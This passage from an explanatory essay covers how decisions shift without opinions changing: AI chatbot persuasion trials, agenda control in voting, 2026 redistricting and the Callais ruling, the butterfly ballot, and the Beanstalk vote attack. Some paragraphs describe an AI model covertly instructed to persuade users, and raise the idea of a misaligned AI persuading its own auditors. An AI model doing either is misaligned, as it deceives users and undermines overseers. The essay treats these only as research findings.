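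The American figures from *Nature* show how much these steps can shrink an effect. Suppose that a chatbot supporting Harris had reached 20 percent of likely Trump voters a month before the election, that likely Trump voters made up half the electorate, and that each point of shift on the scale raised her vote share among those reached by one percentage point. If a third of the 3.9-point shift had lasted until the election, her share of the total vote would have risen by 0.13 percentage points and the margin would have moved by 0.26. The reach and the one-for-one conversion are invented, and the true conversion rate could be higher or lower.

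A campaign can avoid much of the decay in persuasion by talking to people shortly before they vote. People also make some decisions during or just after the conversation, and for those it hardly matters whether the new belief lasts. For example, a signature on a petition still counts if the signer changes their mind a month later.

### Do people act on it?

The donation experiment tested an immediate decision of this kind. Participants talked by text either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers from a British company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. A control group discussed something unrelated. Participants then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Those who talked to the model gave an average of 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The model raised both the number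 of donors and the size of their gifts.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice, and could no longer detect an effect from either the model or the canvassers. The charity still had the money from the first round. Every donation adds to what a charity receives, while extra votes change who wins only if there are enough of them to overcome a rival's lead. The stakes were also low, since participants were giving away a small sum they had just received.

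Petition signing is a better measure of political action. In Hackenburg and colleagues' two experiments on it, a conversation with a model raised signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The researchers counted people as signers only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The lack of correlation between attitude change and signing, mentioned earlier, is based on only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so a moderate correlation could have gone undetected.

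Other evidence suggests that attitudes and actions respond to different things. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Instructing the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst for gaining signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while signatures rose mainly among those who had.

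That last result complicates the chain, because mobilising existing supporters can change a decision without changing anyone's beliefs. In the two-input model, mobilisation changes who takes part, which is part of the procedure, even though it happens through an ordinary persuasive conversation. Beliefs can also change without a detectable change in action, as they sometimes did in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues.

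### Do persuasion scores overstate the danger?

Velez and colleagues think survey experiments probably overstate how much AI persuasion threatens democracies, mainly because chatbots can't force people into political arguments. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, likewise point out that most of this research studies the attitudes of people who were required to see the persuasive material. People seldom bring up elections with chatbots on their own. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting during a week in September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections.

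The experiments also leave out most of the competing influences on real voters. Vargiu and Nai note that voters hear rival campaigns, talk to friends and can close the window. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 responses that language models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. But that is not a very demanding standard, because Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote.

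A company that tried to increase its reach by having its assistant argue more often or more forcefully would risk losing users. Even with the restrained instruction, people in the covert group were somewhat more likely to find the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it. Outsiders could also look for the bias by repeatedly sending the assistant the same questions and comparing its answers over time.

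These are good reasons not to assume that a 21-point survey effect would produce a 21-point swing in an election, but they are weaker reasons to dismiss small effects. The covert instruction allowed the assistant to raise the subject only once per conversation, and the researchers did not train the model to persuade. In the *Science* trial, such training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent. It is also unlikely that participants were just telling researchers what they wanted to hear, since some of the change remained months later.

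The 1-point covert estimate already includes the 40 percent of users who never saw the argument, so it should not be reduced again for them. If a one-sided campaign through an assistant that everybody used had the same net effect, and people voted accordingly, it would narrow the margin by two points, more than three times the movement in the invented election. The two-point figure is an extrapolation from an uncertain estimate, on a subject with few committed partisans, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election. They still accept that an effect of this size could matter in a close election.

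The objections about reach are much weaker when only a few people decide. On the committee that favours A over B by 3 to 2, converting any one of the three A supporters is enough to change the decision. If an assistant talked to each of them separately and had a 10 percent chance of success each time, it would have a 27 percent chance of doing so. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 48 percent of people who began by opposing the AI system's position supported it after the conversation. At that rate, the committee's decision would change 86 percent of the time. Real committee members might be much harder to convert, because they may know the subject well and can hear objections from one another. Some of the 48 percent might also have changed their answers anyway.

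If the committee was already using the assistant to discuss A and B, the assistant also would not have to wait for an opening, as the covert chatbot did. The same applies to people whose job is to check AI systems. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* raises the possibility that a system with misaligned aims could persuade its own auditors, though none of the four trials tested this. The approval experiments by Smith and colleagues used AI agents as reviewers, so they don't show how often a human auditor would give in.

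## How can the agenda change a decision when preferences stay fixed?

Whoever controls the agenda decides which options a group votes on, how those options are grouped, and in what order the votes happen. If no option would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, changing the order alone can change the winner. If such an option exists, the person setting the agenda can still defeat it by putting it up against a group of rivals or leaving it out. Experimenters have steered decisions this way among people whose preferences they had fixed with cash payments. Voters who look ahead can limit the effect, but they need to know roughly what the others want, and in experiments most have needed practice.

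### The order of the votes

Three voters are choosing among A, B and C:

- Voter 1 prefers A to B and B to C.
- Voter 2 prefers B to C and C to A.
- Voter 3 prefers C to A and A to B.

A majority prefers A to B (voters 1 and 3), B to C (voters 1 and 2), and C to A (voters 2 and 3). Riker thought such cycles were normal in politics. Suppose the group votes on two of the options and then puts the winner against the third. Everyone votes sincerely, choosing the option they prefer in each vote.

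If the first vote is between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it is between B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it is between C and A, C wins and then loses to B. The option that enters last always wins, because only one option can beat it and the first vote eliminates that option. When C enters last, for example, B could beat it but has already lost to A.

A chair who wants C therefore only has to suggest choosing between A and B first, which sounds like routine procedure. The members would report the same preferences on a questionnaire before and after the meeting, whichever of the three options won.

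### When one option beats all the others

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a one-to-one majority vote. Under sincere voting, it wins regardless of the order of the pairwise votes, because it beats each option it faces.

This protection can fail when the group votes on sets of options. In the committee of five, three members prefer A to B. Suppose somebody adds a third option, C, which only one member likes best:

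| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | A | B |
| 4 and 5 | B | A | C |

A beats B by 3 to 2 and C by 4 to 1, so A is the Condorcet winner. A chair who wants B can divide the question so that the committee first votes on whether to adopt A, and chooses between B and C only if it rejects A. If each member votes for the side that contains their favourite, members 3, 4 and 5 reject A by 3 to 2, and B then beats C by 4 to 1. Member 3 voted against A in the hope of getting C, but got B, their last choice.

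A chair can also keep the Condorcet winner off the ballot. Palfrey (2014), in *Experiments in Political Economy*, describes a classic model in which an official who wants the largest possible budget makes a single proposal, and the budget is zero if it fails. If the median voter, with as many people wanting more as wanting less, wants a budget of 100 and prefers budgets closer to 100, that voter will slightly prefer a budget just under 200 to nothing, so it passes. A majority would prefer 100 to any other figure but never gets to vote on it. When Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller tested this kind of power in the laboratory, proposers gained from it, but they usually took much less than they could have and offered the others more than the model predicts.

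A designer can also use subcommittees to remove the favourite. In the experiments by Plott and Merlob, one of the 15 options would have beaten all the others in a vote of the full group of ten. The designer split the group into two subcommittees of five, gave each of them seven options, and let the full group vote only on the two options they chose. In one arrangement, the overall favourite went to a subcommittee whose members mostly preferred something else, so it was expected to lose before the full group could vote on it.

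*No Way Out* (Anesi and Yu, 2025) starts from a classical result that the agenda cannot affect the outcome if and only if a Condorcet winner exists. This holds even for votes on sets of options, provided voters look ahead to where each set leads. If Member 3 had looked ahead, they would have seen that rejecting A meant getting B, and would have voted for A.

Anesi and Yu also prove that the same condition, that there is always a Condorcet winner, makes a committee more attractive to lobbyists. For example, a committee might choose a policy each year and learn from the results. Left alone, it would choose policy 2 in the first year and policy 1 in the next two. A lobby that favours policy 1 forces it through in the first year instead. If there is always a Condorcet winner, policy 2 still beats every other untried policy, so the committee chooses either 1 or 2 in the second year. If it chooses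 2, it has tried the same two policies as it would have without the lobby, and it picks policy 1 in the third year. The lobby gets its policy at least twice either way, so intervening cannot leave it worse off. Without a Condorcet winner, the committee might choose a third policy in the second year, and the lobby could end up worse off than if it had done nothing.

### The flying club

The best-known test of agenda control began outside the laboratory, in a large flying club that had to choose a new fleet of aircraft. Michael Levine and Charles Plott, who were members, describe the case in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). Earlier discussions had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members held strong and conflicting opinions about these. The club was going to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Levine and Plott had their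 own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda.

Levine and Plott estimated what the other members wanted from earlier meetings and personal knowledge, and designed a series of votes that they expected to end with the fleet they preferred. The club chose that fleet. Levine and Plott then sent members a questionnaire to learn more about their preferences. According to Palfrey, one of the losing fleets was a Condorcet winner.

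One meeting is weak evidence that the agenda caused the result, since nobody knows what the club would have chosen under a different one. Levine and Plott therefore ran laboratory groups of 21 people, who chose among five options by majority vote. Each person saw only their own list of how much money they would receive for each result. Option A was the Condorcet winner, meaning it beat every other option head to head, and E lost to all of them. The other three formed a cycle, with B beating C, C beating D, and D beating B. The researchers varied the agenda and kept the payoffs the same.

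In one agenda, the group first chose between the sets {A, B} and {C, D, E}. If it picked {A, B}, it then voted between A and B. If it picked {C, D, E}, it voted between C and {D, E}, and if {D, E} won, between D and E.

To predict such votes, Levine and Plott assumed that each person chooses between sets by one of three rules of thumb: vote for the set that contains their favourite option, avoid the set that contains their least favourite, or pick the set with the higher average payoff. The result can depend heavily on which rules the members use. In the committee of five, A loses the first vote if all the members pursue their favourites, but wins it 5 to 0 if they all try to avoid their worst option. Levine and Plott used pilot groups to estimate how common each rule was, then designed four agendas, most of which were meant to produce something other than A.

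Three of the four agendas produced the intended option. The fourth group chose A, the Condorcet winner, contrary to the researchers' prediction. It was also the only group allowed to take a straw vote on a choice further down the agenda, so its members could learn where a branch would lead before committing to it.

The experiment had only four decisions, but the result would be surprising if the agenda had no effect. Groups that always found the Condorcet winner would have hit at most one of the four targets, and groups that picked at random would have hit three or more only about 3 percent of the time. Plott and Levine concluded that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental". Their 1977 and 1978 articles are not separate confirmations, however, because both grew out of the same working paper, Levine and Plott (1975), *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*.

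The laboratory rules also let participants discuss the options but barred them from making threats, offering side payments or saying exactly how much an option was worth to them. Several theories predicted that the agenda would matter less if people could talk more freely. Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978), in *Communication and Agenda Influence*, tested this in a setting designed to encourage discussion and found that the agenda was still a predominant factor in the final choice.

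#### What the agenda hides

An agenda limits the choices open to voters at each step, but it also limits what they can learn about each other's preferences, which Levine and Plott pointed out as a complication in their results. In the committee of five, Member 3 votes against A only because they don't know that the other four all prefer B to C. Telling Member 3 this, or holding a straw vote on B and C, would probably save A.

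Part of the agenda's effect therefore depends on second-order beliefs, even though nobody's preferences change. The chair has arranged the votes so that member 3 must choose before finding out what the others want, but has not persuaded member 3 of anything. An evaluator who asked about the other members would learn that member 3 doesn't know their preferences, which is easy to overlook with a test designed to detect false beliefs.

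### Paying people to have a preference

Economists call the method in these experiments "induced preferences". Participants might receive £10 if the group chooses A, £6 for B and £2 for C, with different amounts for different people. The options usually have letters instead of names, so nobody arrives with an opinion about them.

This is the cleanest known way to hold preferences constant, because the experimenter sets each person's preferences instead of inferring them from a questionnaire or ballot, which could be wrong. A persuasive speech that changes someone's vote still doesn't change what option A pays them. In the two-input model, the experimenter fixes V and changes only P, so a consistent difference in outcomes between agendas must come from P. Preferences weren't fixed this way in the flying club, where members might have changed their minds about the aircraft during the meeting.

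But people do care about things other than their own payment. Palfrey describes another experiment by Eavey and Miller, in which small committees could choose either the Condorcet winner or a different option that gave everyone a reasonable payoff. Eight out of ten committees chose the fair option. Stephen Salant and Eban Goodstein later argued that this result doesn't necessarily show concern for fairness, because the participants may simply have ignored small differences in payment. On either explanation, the payoffs did not fully describe what people wanted.

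People can also behave differently when the options are artificial. In *Majoritarian Bargaining over Budgetary Divisions and Policy*, Baranski, Haas and Morton (2020) had people bargain over a sum of money and a donation to a political interest group. Participants gave up money to get the policy they preferred, and induced preferences over invented policies did not reproduce this bargaining behaviour. Experiments with payoffs can therefore show that an agenda can change a decision by itself, but they are a poor guide to how often it would do so among people with real convictions.

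### How far can an agenda lead?

In 1976, the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that, under certain conditions, an agenda can take a group from any option to any other. In his theorem, options are points in a space with at least two dimensions, such as a tax rate and a level of defence spending. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it. Everybody votes sincerely at each step, as if that vote were the last. If there is no Condorcet winner, some finite series of majority votes leads from any starting point to any other, even one that every voter likes less than the starting point.

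The condition that no Condorcet winner exists is easy to meet in two dimensions. Plott showed in 1967 that, with an odd number of voters who all have different ideal points, a Condorcet winner in two dimensions must lie on one voter's ideal point, and the other voters must form pairs on opposite sides of it. A small change in one voter's ideal point usually breaks this symmetry. In one dimension, by contrast, the median voter's ideal point is always a Condorcet winner.

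Dividing money has the same kind of instability and is easier to follow. Three members share £90, and each wants as much as possible. Somebody who favours member 3 sets the agenda:

| Current division (members 1, 2, 3) | Proposal | Members in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30 | 45, 45, 0 | 1 and 2 |
| 45, 45, 0 | 50, 0, 40 | 1 and 3 |
| 50, 0, 40 | 0, 5, 85 | 2 and 3 |

Every proposal passes by 2 to 1. After three votes, member 3's share has risen from £30 to £85, although no member's preferences have changed.

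Experiments do not support the conclusion some political scientists drew from McKelvey's theorem, that anything could happen once there was no Condorcet winner. Morris Fiorina and Plott ran committees of five in which any member could propose any point on a blackboard and nobody controlled the agenda. Palfrey reports that when a Condorcet winner existed, the committees tended to finish near it, although only 10 of the 50 chose it exactly. When Fiorina and Plott moved one voter's ideal point slightly, so that no Condorcet winner existed, the results still clustered in much the same way.

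The theorem describes where an agenda setter could lead a group, but these committees had no agenda setter. In a later experiment, Roger Kormendi and Plott gave one of the five members the power to block proposals. The results fell between the original Condorcet winner and that member's ideal point, as the theory predicted.

### Can voters defend themselves?

In the £90 example, member 1 votes to raise their share from £45 to £50 and ends up with nothing. If member 1 had known which proposal was coming next, they would have done better to turn down the extra £5, because members 1 and 2 could then have defeated the last proposal and kept £45 each. Turning down the £5 would be strategic voting, which voting theory calls "manipulation", but here member 1 would be using it as a defence.

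In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about voting rules that pick a single winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, then either one voter dictates the result or some voter will sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. The same preferences under the same procedure can therefore lead to different decisions, depending on whether people vote sincerely. The formula O = F(V, P) omits this factor, so an evaluator who wants to predict the outcome also has to assume something about whether people will vote sincerely.

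The three-voter cycle shows how much the assumption matters:

| Order of votes | Winner if all vote sincerely | Winner if all vote strategically |
|---|---|---|
| A against B, then C | C | B |
| B against C, then A | A | C |
| C against A, then B | B | A |

In the top row, voter 1 likes A best but supports B in the first vote because A would lose to C in the second. B then beats C. A chair who wanted C and expected sincere votes would fail, but a chair who expects strategic votes can still get C by saving A for the second vote. Eckel and Holt (1989), in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, therefore say that the agenda setter can control the decision if it is known whether people vote sincerely or strategically.

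Eckel and Holt ran eight sessions in which nine people, with induced preferences that formed a cycle, met ten times. At the first meeting, none of the 24 people who had a reason to vote strategically did so, but they learned with practice. In all ten cases where the preferences stayed the same for at least two meetings in a row, the group reached the strategic result, whether or not participants knew how many people held each preference. When the researchers reassigned the preferences after every meeting, groups reached it only if they had that information.

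*Results on Sophisticated Voting in an Experimental Setting* (1988), by Roberta Herzberg and Rick Wilson, describes a simpler task. Each participant voted alongside four computerised voters and had enough information to work out exactly how those four would vote. Sincere results were still more common than strategic ones, whether there were four, six or eight options. Palfrey points out that participants knew the computers were voting sincerely, which may have encouraged them to vote sincerely too.

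These experiments suggest that a group voting on an unfamiliar question for the first time has little protection against agenda manipulation. Experienced legislators might do much better, but this would be hard to confirm from their voting records. Austen-Smith (1987) proved in *Sophisticated sincerity* that when the agenda is set from within the group and everyone knows everyone's preferences, strategic votes look the same as sincere ones.

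Members could also try to punish a chair who abuses the agenda. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy (2020) had committees of three vote on three separate proposals, each of which gave one member six points and took two from each of the others. Purely selfish members would reject all three in any order. In practice, people supported each other's proposals in the hope of a favour in return, which helped the proposals that came up early. Chairs gained by putting their own proposal first, especially when votes were public. Members who lost out supported the chair's proposal less often, mostly in secret ballots, but the drop was too small to make the tactic unprofitable.

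Even perfect foresight may not help against a chair who can choose each proposal after seeing the previous result. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, give an example with four policies. The chair likes W best, followed by X, Y and Z, but has no vote. Z is in force, and there are three rounds in which the chair can propose a replacement. The voters rank the policies as follows:

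- Voter 1: Z, W, X, Y
- Voter 2: X, Y, Z, W
- Voter 3: Y, Z, W, X

The chair proposes Y, then X, then W, and a majority approves each one. If voters are short-sighted, the majority approves each proposal because they prefer it to the policy it would replace. Voters who look ahead know that if they reject Y in the first round, the chair can still use the remaining two rounds to reach X. The first vote is therefore a choice between W and X, and voters 1 and 3 prefer W. In the second round they face the same choice and make the same decision. All three voters would rather have kept Z than end up with W, but they cannot commit to keeping it, because if Z were still in force in the last round, the chair would propose Y and voters 2 and 3 would accept.

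If the chair had to announce all the proposals in advance, voters who looked ahead could hold the chair to X, the second choice. Ali and colleagues prove that a chair who can adapt the proposals as voting proceeds gets their favourite if there are enough rounds and if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that both the chair and a majority prefer. The second condition holds when a group is dividing money, and almost always when policies vary in three or more dimensions. The proof also depends on a known final round. In models where the group can reopen the question indefinitely, the chair has much less power, so a chair may gain by inventing a deadline.

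## How can votes be diluted or misrecorded without changing anyone's opinion?

The same opinions can produce a different result if somebody redraws the voting districts, if voters mark choices they did not intend because the ballot is confusing, or if somebody acquires extra voting power. To measure the effect, researchers recount the same opinions under another procedure. Their estimate can depend on which procedure they choose, and they need a record of opinions that the suspect procedure has not already distorted.

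### Fifteen voters in three districts

Fifteen voters are divided into three districts of five, and each district elects one representative. Six voters support party X and nine support party Y. If the districts contain three, three and zero X supporters, X wins two seats. If each district contains two, X wins none, although every voter votes the same way in both cases.

Those are the extremes. If somebody assigned the voters to districts at random, ignoring where they live, the possible results would come up this often:

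| X supporters in the three districts | Seats for X | Share of random assignments |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 0 | 2 | 6.0% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 59.9% |
| 4, 1, 1 | 1 | 7.5% |
| 4, 2, 0 | 1 | 6.0% |
| 5, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.6% |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 20.0% |

X would win 0.86 seats on average, or 29 percent of the seats with 40 percent of the vote, and the map that gives X no seats comes up one time in five. A party may therefore win less than its proportional share simply because of how districts ordinarily convert votes into seats, even if nobody manipulated the map.

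Researchers make the same comparison for real states, where geography limits how districts can be drawn. A program takes small areas with recorded past votes, such as precincts, and joins neighbouring ones into districts of nearly equal population, following the state's other rules, such as keeping counties whole. The researchers generate thousands of maps this way and use the same precinct votes to calculate how many seats each party would have won under each map. If the state's real map gives one party more seats than almost all the simulated maps do, the geography and the programmed rules probably do not explain the difference.

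The Rational Moderate's *Redistricting in 2026* (2026), an analysis on a policy blog, uses 5,000 simulated maps for each state. Illinois's map and Texas's pre-2025 map were both extreme compared with their simulated alternatives, in opposite directions. An extreme result is good evidence that something other than the rules programmed into the simulation shaped the map, but it does not identify the cause. The legislature may have had an aim that the researchers left out of the program, such as keeping a particular community together.

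### Did the 2026 maps change the result?

Before the 2026 midterm elections, President Trump urged Republican-led states to redraw their congressional districts in the party's favour, and California responded with a map that favoured Democrats. In June, Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026) estimated the overall effect, using the 2024 presidential vote as the baseline. To win a majority in the House of Representatives, Democrats would have had to beat Kamala Harris's 2024 margins by 3.1 points under the old maps and 4.9 points under the new ones. The redrawing therefore gave Republicans an advantage of nearly two points in national margin without any voter changing sides. According to PBS's *Republicans won the redistricting battle* (2026), the party could expect to gain about ten seats if the districts worked as intended.

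Democrats then won at least 257 of the 435 seats. Cameron (2026) reported in *Why Republican redistricting flopped* that Republicans lost all nine of the redrawn seats that forecasters had rated as toss-ups or favouring the Democrats. Some Democrats argued that the new maps had backfired.

Maps can backfire because a party that spreads its supporters over more districts wins each by a smaller margin. In the fifteen-voter example, the best map for Y puts two X supporters in every district. If one Y supporter in each district then switches to X, X wins all three seats. On the 3, 3, 0 map, which looked much worse for Y, one switch in each district would leave Y with one seat.

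We can't tell from the number of seats lost whether this happened in 2026, because opinions and maps both changed. In *Did Re-Redistricting Actually Hurt Republicans?*, the elections analyst Sean Trende (2026) separated the two effects by estimating what the 2026 results would have been under the old maps. For each state, he compared every district's result with its 2024 presidential margin, took the median change, and applied it to the old districts.

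Republicans had designed North Carolina's new map to win 11 of the 14 seats, but the median swing against them was about 17.4 points, and Democrats were on course to win ten. Applying the same swing to the previous map also gave Democrats ten. In Texas, Republicans had hoped to gain five seats, but they gained one and lost two others. Trende thinks they would have lost those two on the old map as well.

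In Utah, by contrast, a court threw out the state's map for violating an anti-gerrymandering law and imposed one that put Salt Lake City's Democrats in a single district. The new map guaranteed Democrats one seat, but Trende's method suggests that three Republicans could have lost on the old map.

Other analysts reached broadly similar conclusions. A *New York Times* analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn’t Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026), found that only North Carolina's redraw seemed to have backfired, and only barely. Republicans won several more seats than they would have on the 2024 maps, Rakich (2026) estimated in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*

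Trende made these estimates before officials finished counting votes, and calls the method imperfect. It assumes people would have voted the same way in their old districts. But some incumbents faced unfamiliar voters, different challengers might have run, and a Supreme Court ruling on voting rights may have raised Black turnout in some states. The swing also combines changed minds with changes in turnout and candidates.

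The estimated effect of a new map depends on how people are assumed to vote. North Carolina's redraw gave Republicans one extra seat if people voted as its designers expected, but no extra seats if they voted as Trende estimates they did. Anyone who reports the effect of a changed procedure therefore has to say which set of opinions they assumed.

### How American courts test for dilution

Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 prohibits voting practices that deny or abridge the right to vote because of race. Voters have used it mainly to challenge maps that dilute a minority's votes, meaning that its members can all vote but their votes carry less weight. In *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), the Supreme Court set three preconditions for such a claim, which the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) lists:

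- The minority group is large and geographically compact enough to form a majority in a single-member district.
- Its members are politically cohesive.
- The white majority votes as a bloc, and so can usually defeat the minority's preferred candidate.

A challenger who met all three then had to show, from "the totality of the circumstances", that elections were not equally open to the group.

Suppose the six X supporters belong to a racial minority, live near one another, and are split evenly across the three districts, two in each. They all favour the same party and could form a majority in at least one district if the lines were drawn differently, but the other nine voters defeat them in all three. In *Gingles*, the Court in effect asked whether the same votes would have elected somebody else on another reasonable map.

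The Supreme Court changed the test in *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided by six votes to three on 29 April 2026. One of Louisiana's six congressional districts had a Black majority. After a federal judge held that Section 2 probably required a second, the legislature drew one, and a group of non-Black voters challenged the new map. The Court ruled that Section 2 had not required the extra district and that drawing it was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander.

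The majority kept the *Gingles* framework but made each part harder to satisfy. Challengers must produce an alternative map without using race as a criterion, and it must achieve all the state's lawful aims as well as the state's own map does. Those aims can include partisan advantage, because the Court had ruled in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019) that federal courts cannot hear claims of partisan gerrymandering. They must also show racial bloc voting that party loyalty does not explain. The evidence as a whole must support a "strong inference" that the state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race.

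Computer-drawn maps are central to the majority's reasoning. The majority imagines an algorithm that draws districts using the state's chosen criteria, and holds that minority voters are entitled to whatever chance of electing their candidate those criteria happen to produce. If the algorithm produces many maps with majority-minority districts, and the state has no legitimate reason for rejecting all of them, a court may infer a racial motive.

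This gives the state considerable power over the comparison. If the state in the fifteen-voter example declares that it wants Y to win all three seats, only the 2, 2, 2 pattern qualifies. The challengers cannot offer maps on which the same six votes would win one or two seats. Justice Elena Kagan made a similar objection in dissent, writing that a "State need do nothing more than announce a partisan gerrymander" unless there is smoking-gun evidence of a racial motive.

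The majority relies partly on the Fifteenth Amendment, which it reads as prohibiting only intentional discrimination. On that reading, Congress cannot enforce the amendment by banning maps merely for their unequal effects. The majority also argues that where race and party are closely correlated, litigants could present a partisan complaint as a racial one. Stanford Law School's *Bang, Bang, Bang* disputes the majority's reading of Section 2, which Congress amended in 1982 to cover practices that result in less opportunity for minority voters. Courts then applied it to results as well as intentions for decades.

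The ruling sped up a round of redistricting that had begun in 2025, when Texas redrew its map. NPR's *How predominantly Black areas in 6 states have been split up* (2026) describes new maps in Texas, Florida, Louisiana, Alabama, Tennessee and North Carolina that divided Black communities and put them in majority-white areas, much like the 2, 2, 2 pattern. Republicans said they were only seeking partisan advantage, the defence that *Callais* allows. Hutzler's *With Voting Rights Act gutted, Supreme Court vacates discrimination finding* (2026) reports that in October the Court sent two cases from Washington state back for reconsideration under the new test and vacated a ruling that a map there discriminated against Latino voters.

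State courts can also set a standard, as the Utah case shows. Congress could act too, and the Congressional Research Service mentions bills that would require independent commissions or prohibit mid-decade redistricting.

### The butterfly ballot

A ballot can also change a result by failing to record what voters want. In the 2000 presidential election, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. In *The Butterfly Did It*, Wand, Shotts and colleagues (2001) concluded that the ballot in Palm Beach County had caused more than 2,000 Democrats to vote by mistake for Pat Buchanan, the candidate of the small Reform Party.

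The ballot listed candidates in two columns with a single line of punch holes between them. The first hole was for Bush, at the top of the left column. The second was for Buchanan, at the top of the right column, and the third was for the Democrat, Al Gore, who came second on the left. A Gore supporter who read only the left column could easily punch the second hole. Bush supporters were much less likely to make this mistake, because both their candidate and his hole came first.

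Buchanan received 3,411 votes in the county. Wand and colleagues predicted 438 from its past voting and demographics, and none of the other counties among the 3,053 they analysed was as far from its prediction. However, an unusual total is not enough to identify the cause. The second-largest anomaly was in Jasper County, South Carolina, where a precinct with voting-machine problems recorded one vote each for Bush and Gore and 239 for Buchanan.

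#### Ruling out real support

Palm Beach used the butterfly layout only on election-day ballots. Absentee voters had an ordinary ballot, so genuine support for Buchanan should have appeared in both groups. He won 0.85 percent of election-day votes and 0.22 percent of absentee votes. At the absentee rate, he would have received 854 election-day votes instead of 3,310, which suggests that about 2,456 of his votes were mistakes.

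Absentee voters are not a random sample of voters, since they include groups such as soldiers stationed abroad. Wand and colleagues therefore compared Buchanan's share of election-day and absentee ballots in all 67 Florida counties. If absentee voters simply liked Buchanan less, similar gaps should have appeared in other counties. Palm Beach's gap was 6.3 standard deviations from zero, and the next largest positive gap was 1.65 standard deviations from zero.

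To test whether Buchanan had some special appeal to local Democrats, the researchers used records of individual ballots, which show how the same person voted for president and for the Senate. Among people who chose the Democratic Senate candidate, about ten in a thousand voted for Buchanan on the butterfly ballot, compared with fewer than two in a thousand on the absentee ballot. A campaign message could explain this difference only if it won over Democrats who voted in person but not those who voted by post.

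Across the whole county, this difference comes to about 2,300 mistaken votes. Nearly 90 percent of absentee voters who chose the Democratic Senate candidate also chose Gore, so the researchers estimated that he lost at least 2,000 votes.

A concentration of Reform Party supporters in Democratic neighbourhoods also does not explain Buchanan's excess votes, because the party's candidates for other offices did worse in Democratic precincts, while Buchanan did better there. Broken machines or fraud in a few places do not explain the excess either, because it appeared throughout the county.

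#### An effect that nobody intended

Theresa LePore, the official who designed the ballot, reportedly used two columns to make the type larger. Gore probably lost the presidency because of that decision, though nobody had tried to take votes from him. If somebody had chosen the same layout to hurt Gore, the voting data would look identical. Evidence that a procedure changed an outcome is therefore not enough to prove manipulation. An investigator would also need evidence about the choice, such as whether the designer knew which voters would make mistakes or repeatedly picked layouts that hurt the same side.

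A test of beliefs would not have detected the effect, because Gore's supporters preferred him before and after they voted, and many did not know they had voted for somebody else. A hand recount would not have detected it either, because a clearly punched hole for Buchanan looks the same whether or not the voter meant to vote for him.

The newspapers that inspected Florida's ballots after the election studied a different question, which was how to treat ballots the machines had not counted. Wand and colleagues report the results of the *Miami Herald*, which studied 111,261 ballots with votes for more than one presidential candidate and 64,826 with no recorded vote. The winner of the state, and therefore the presidency, depended on the standard used to judge the ballots with no recorded vote. Gore won Florida by 332 or 242 votes under two standards, and Bush won by 407 or 152 under two others.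 The number of butterfly ballot mistakes exceeded all four margins, so correcting them would have given Gore the state under any of these standards.

### Borrowed votes and automated votes

Some voting procedures let people acquire more votes. Beanstalk was a cryptocurrency project whose users voted on its rules and funds in proportion to what they had deposited. In April 2022, an attacker borrowed a huge sum, deposited it, and gained the two-thirds majority needed to pass a proposal immediately. The proposal transferred the project's funds to the attacker, who repaid the loan within the same transaction. The project lost roughly $180 million.

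The attack involved almost no persuasion. The attacker had posted the proposal about a day earlier, so other users could have read it, but none of them had to agree for it to pass. If existing users hold 100 votes and all oppose a proposal, someone who adds 200 votes can still pass it with a two-thirds majority.

If Beanstalk had counted only the deposits that people held when the attacker posted the proposal, the borrowed money would have carried no votes and the proposal would almost certainly have failed. The attack resembles control by adding voters, but *Approximating Electoral Control Problems* (Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as something done by whoever runs the election, and the Beanstalk attacker was an outsider who used the existing rules.

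Votes are easier to dilute in online polls, because one person can often use a program to vote many times. In 2009, users of the message board 4chan used automated voting to put the site's founder first in *Time* magazine's online poll of the world's most influential people. They also arranged the ranking so that the initials of the leading names spelled out a private joke. No real distribution of opinion would have produced that ranking, so the interference was obvious, but someone who only wanted to change the winner would have no reason to leave such a clue.

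Automated accounts are easier to classify than the two newcomers who joined the committee of five. Their votes should be left out of the recount because a voting program has no view about the question. The newcomers had real views, so whether to count their votes depends on who ought to belong to the committee.

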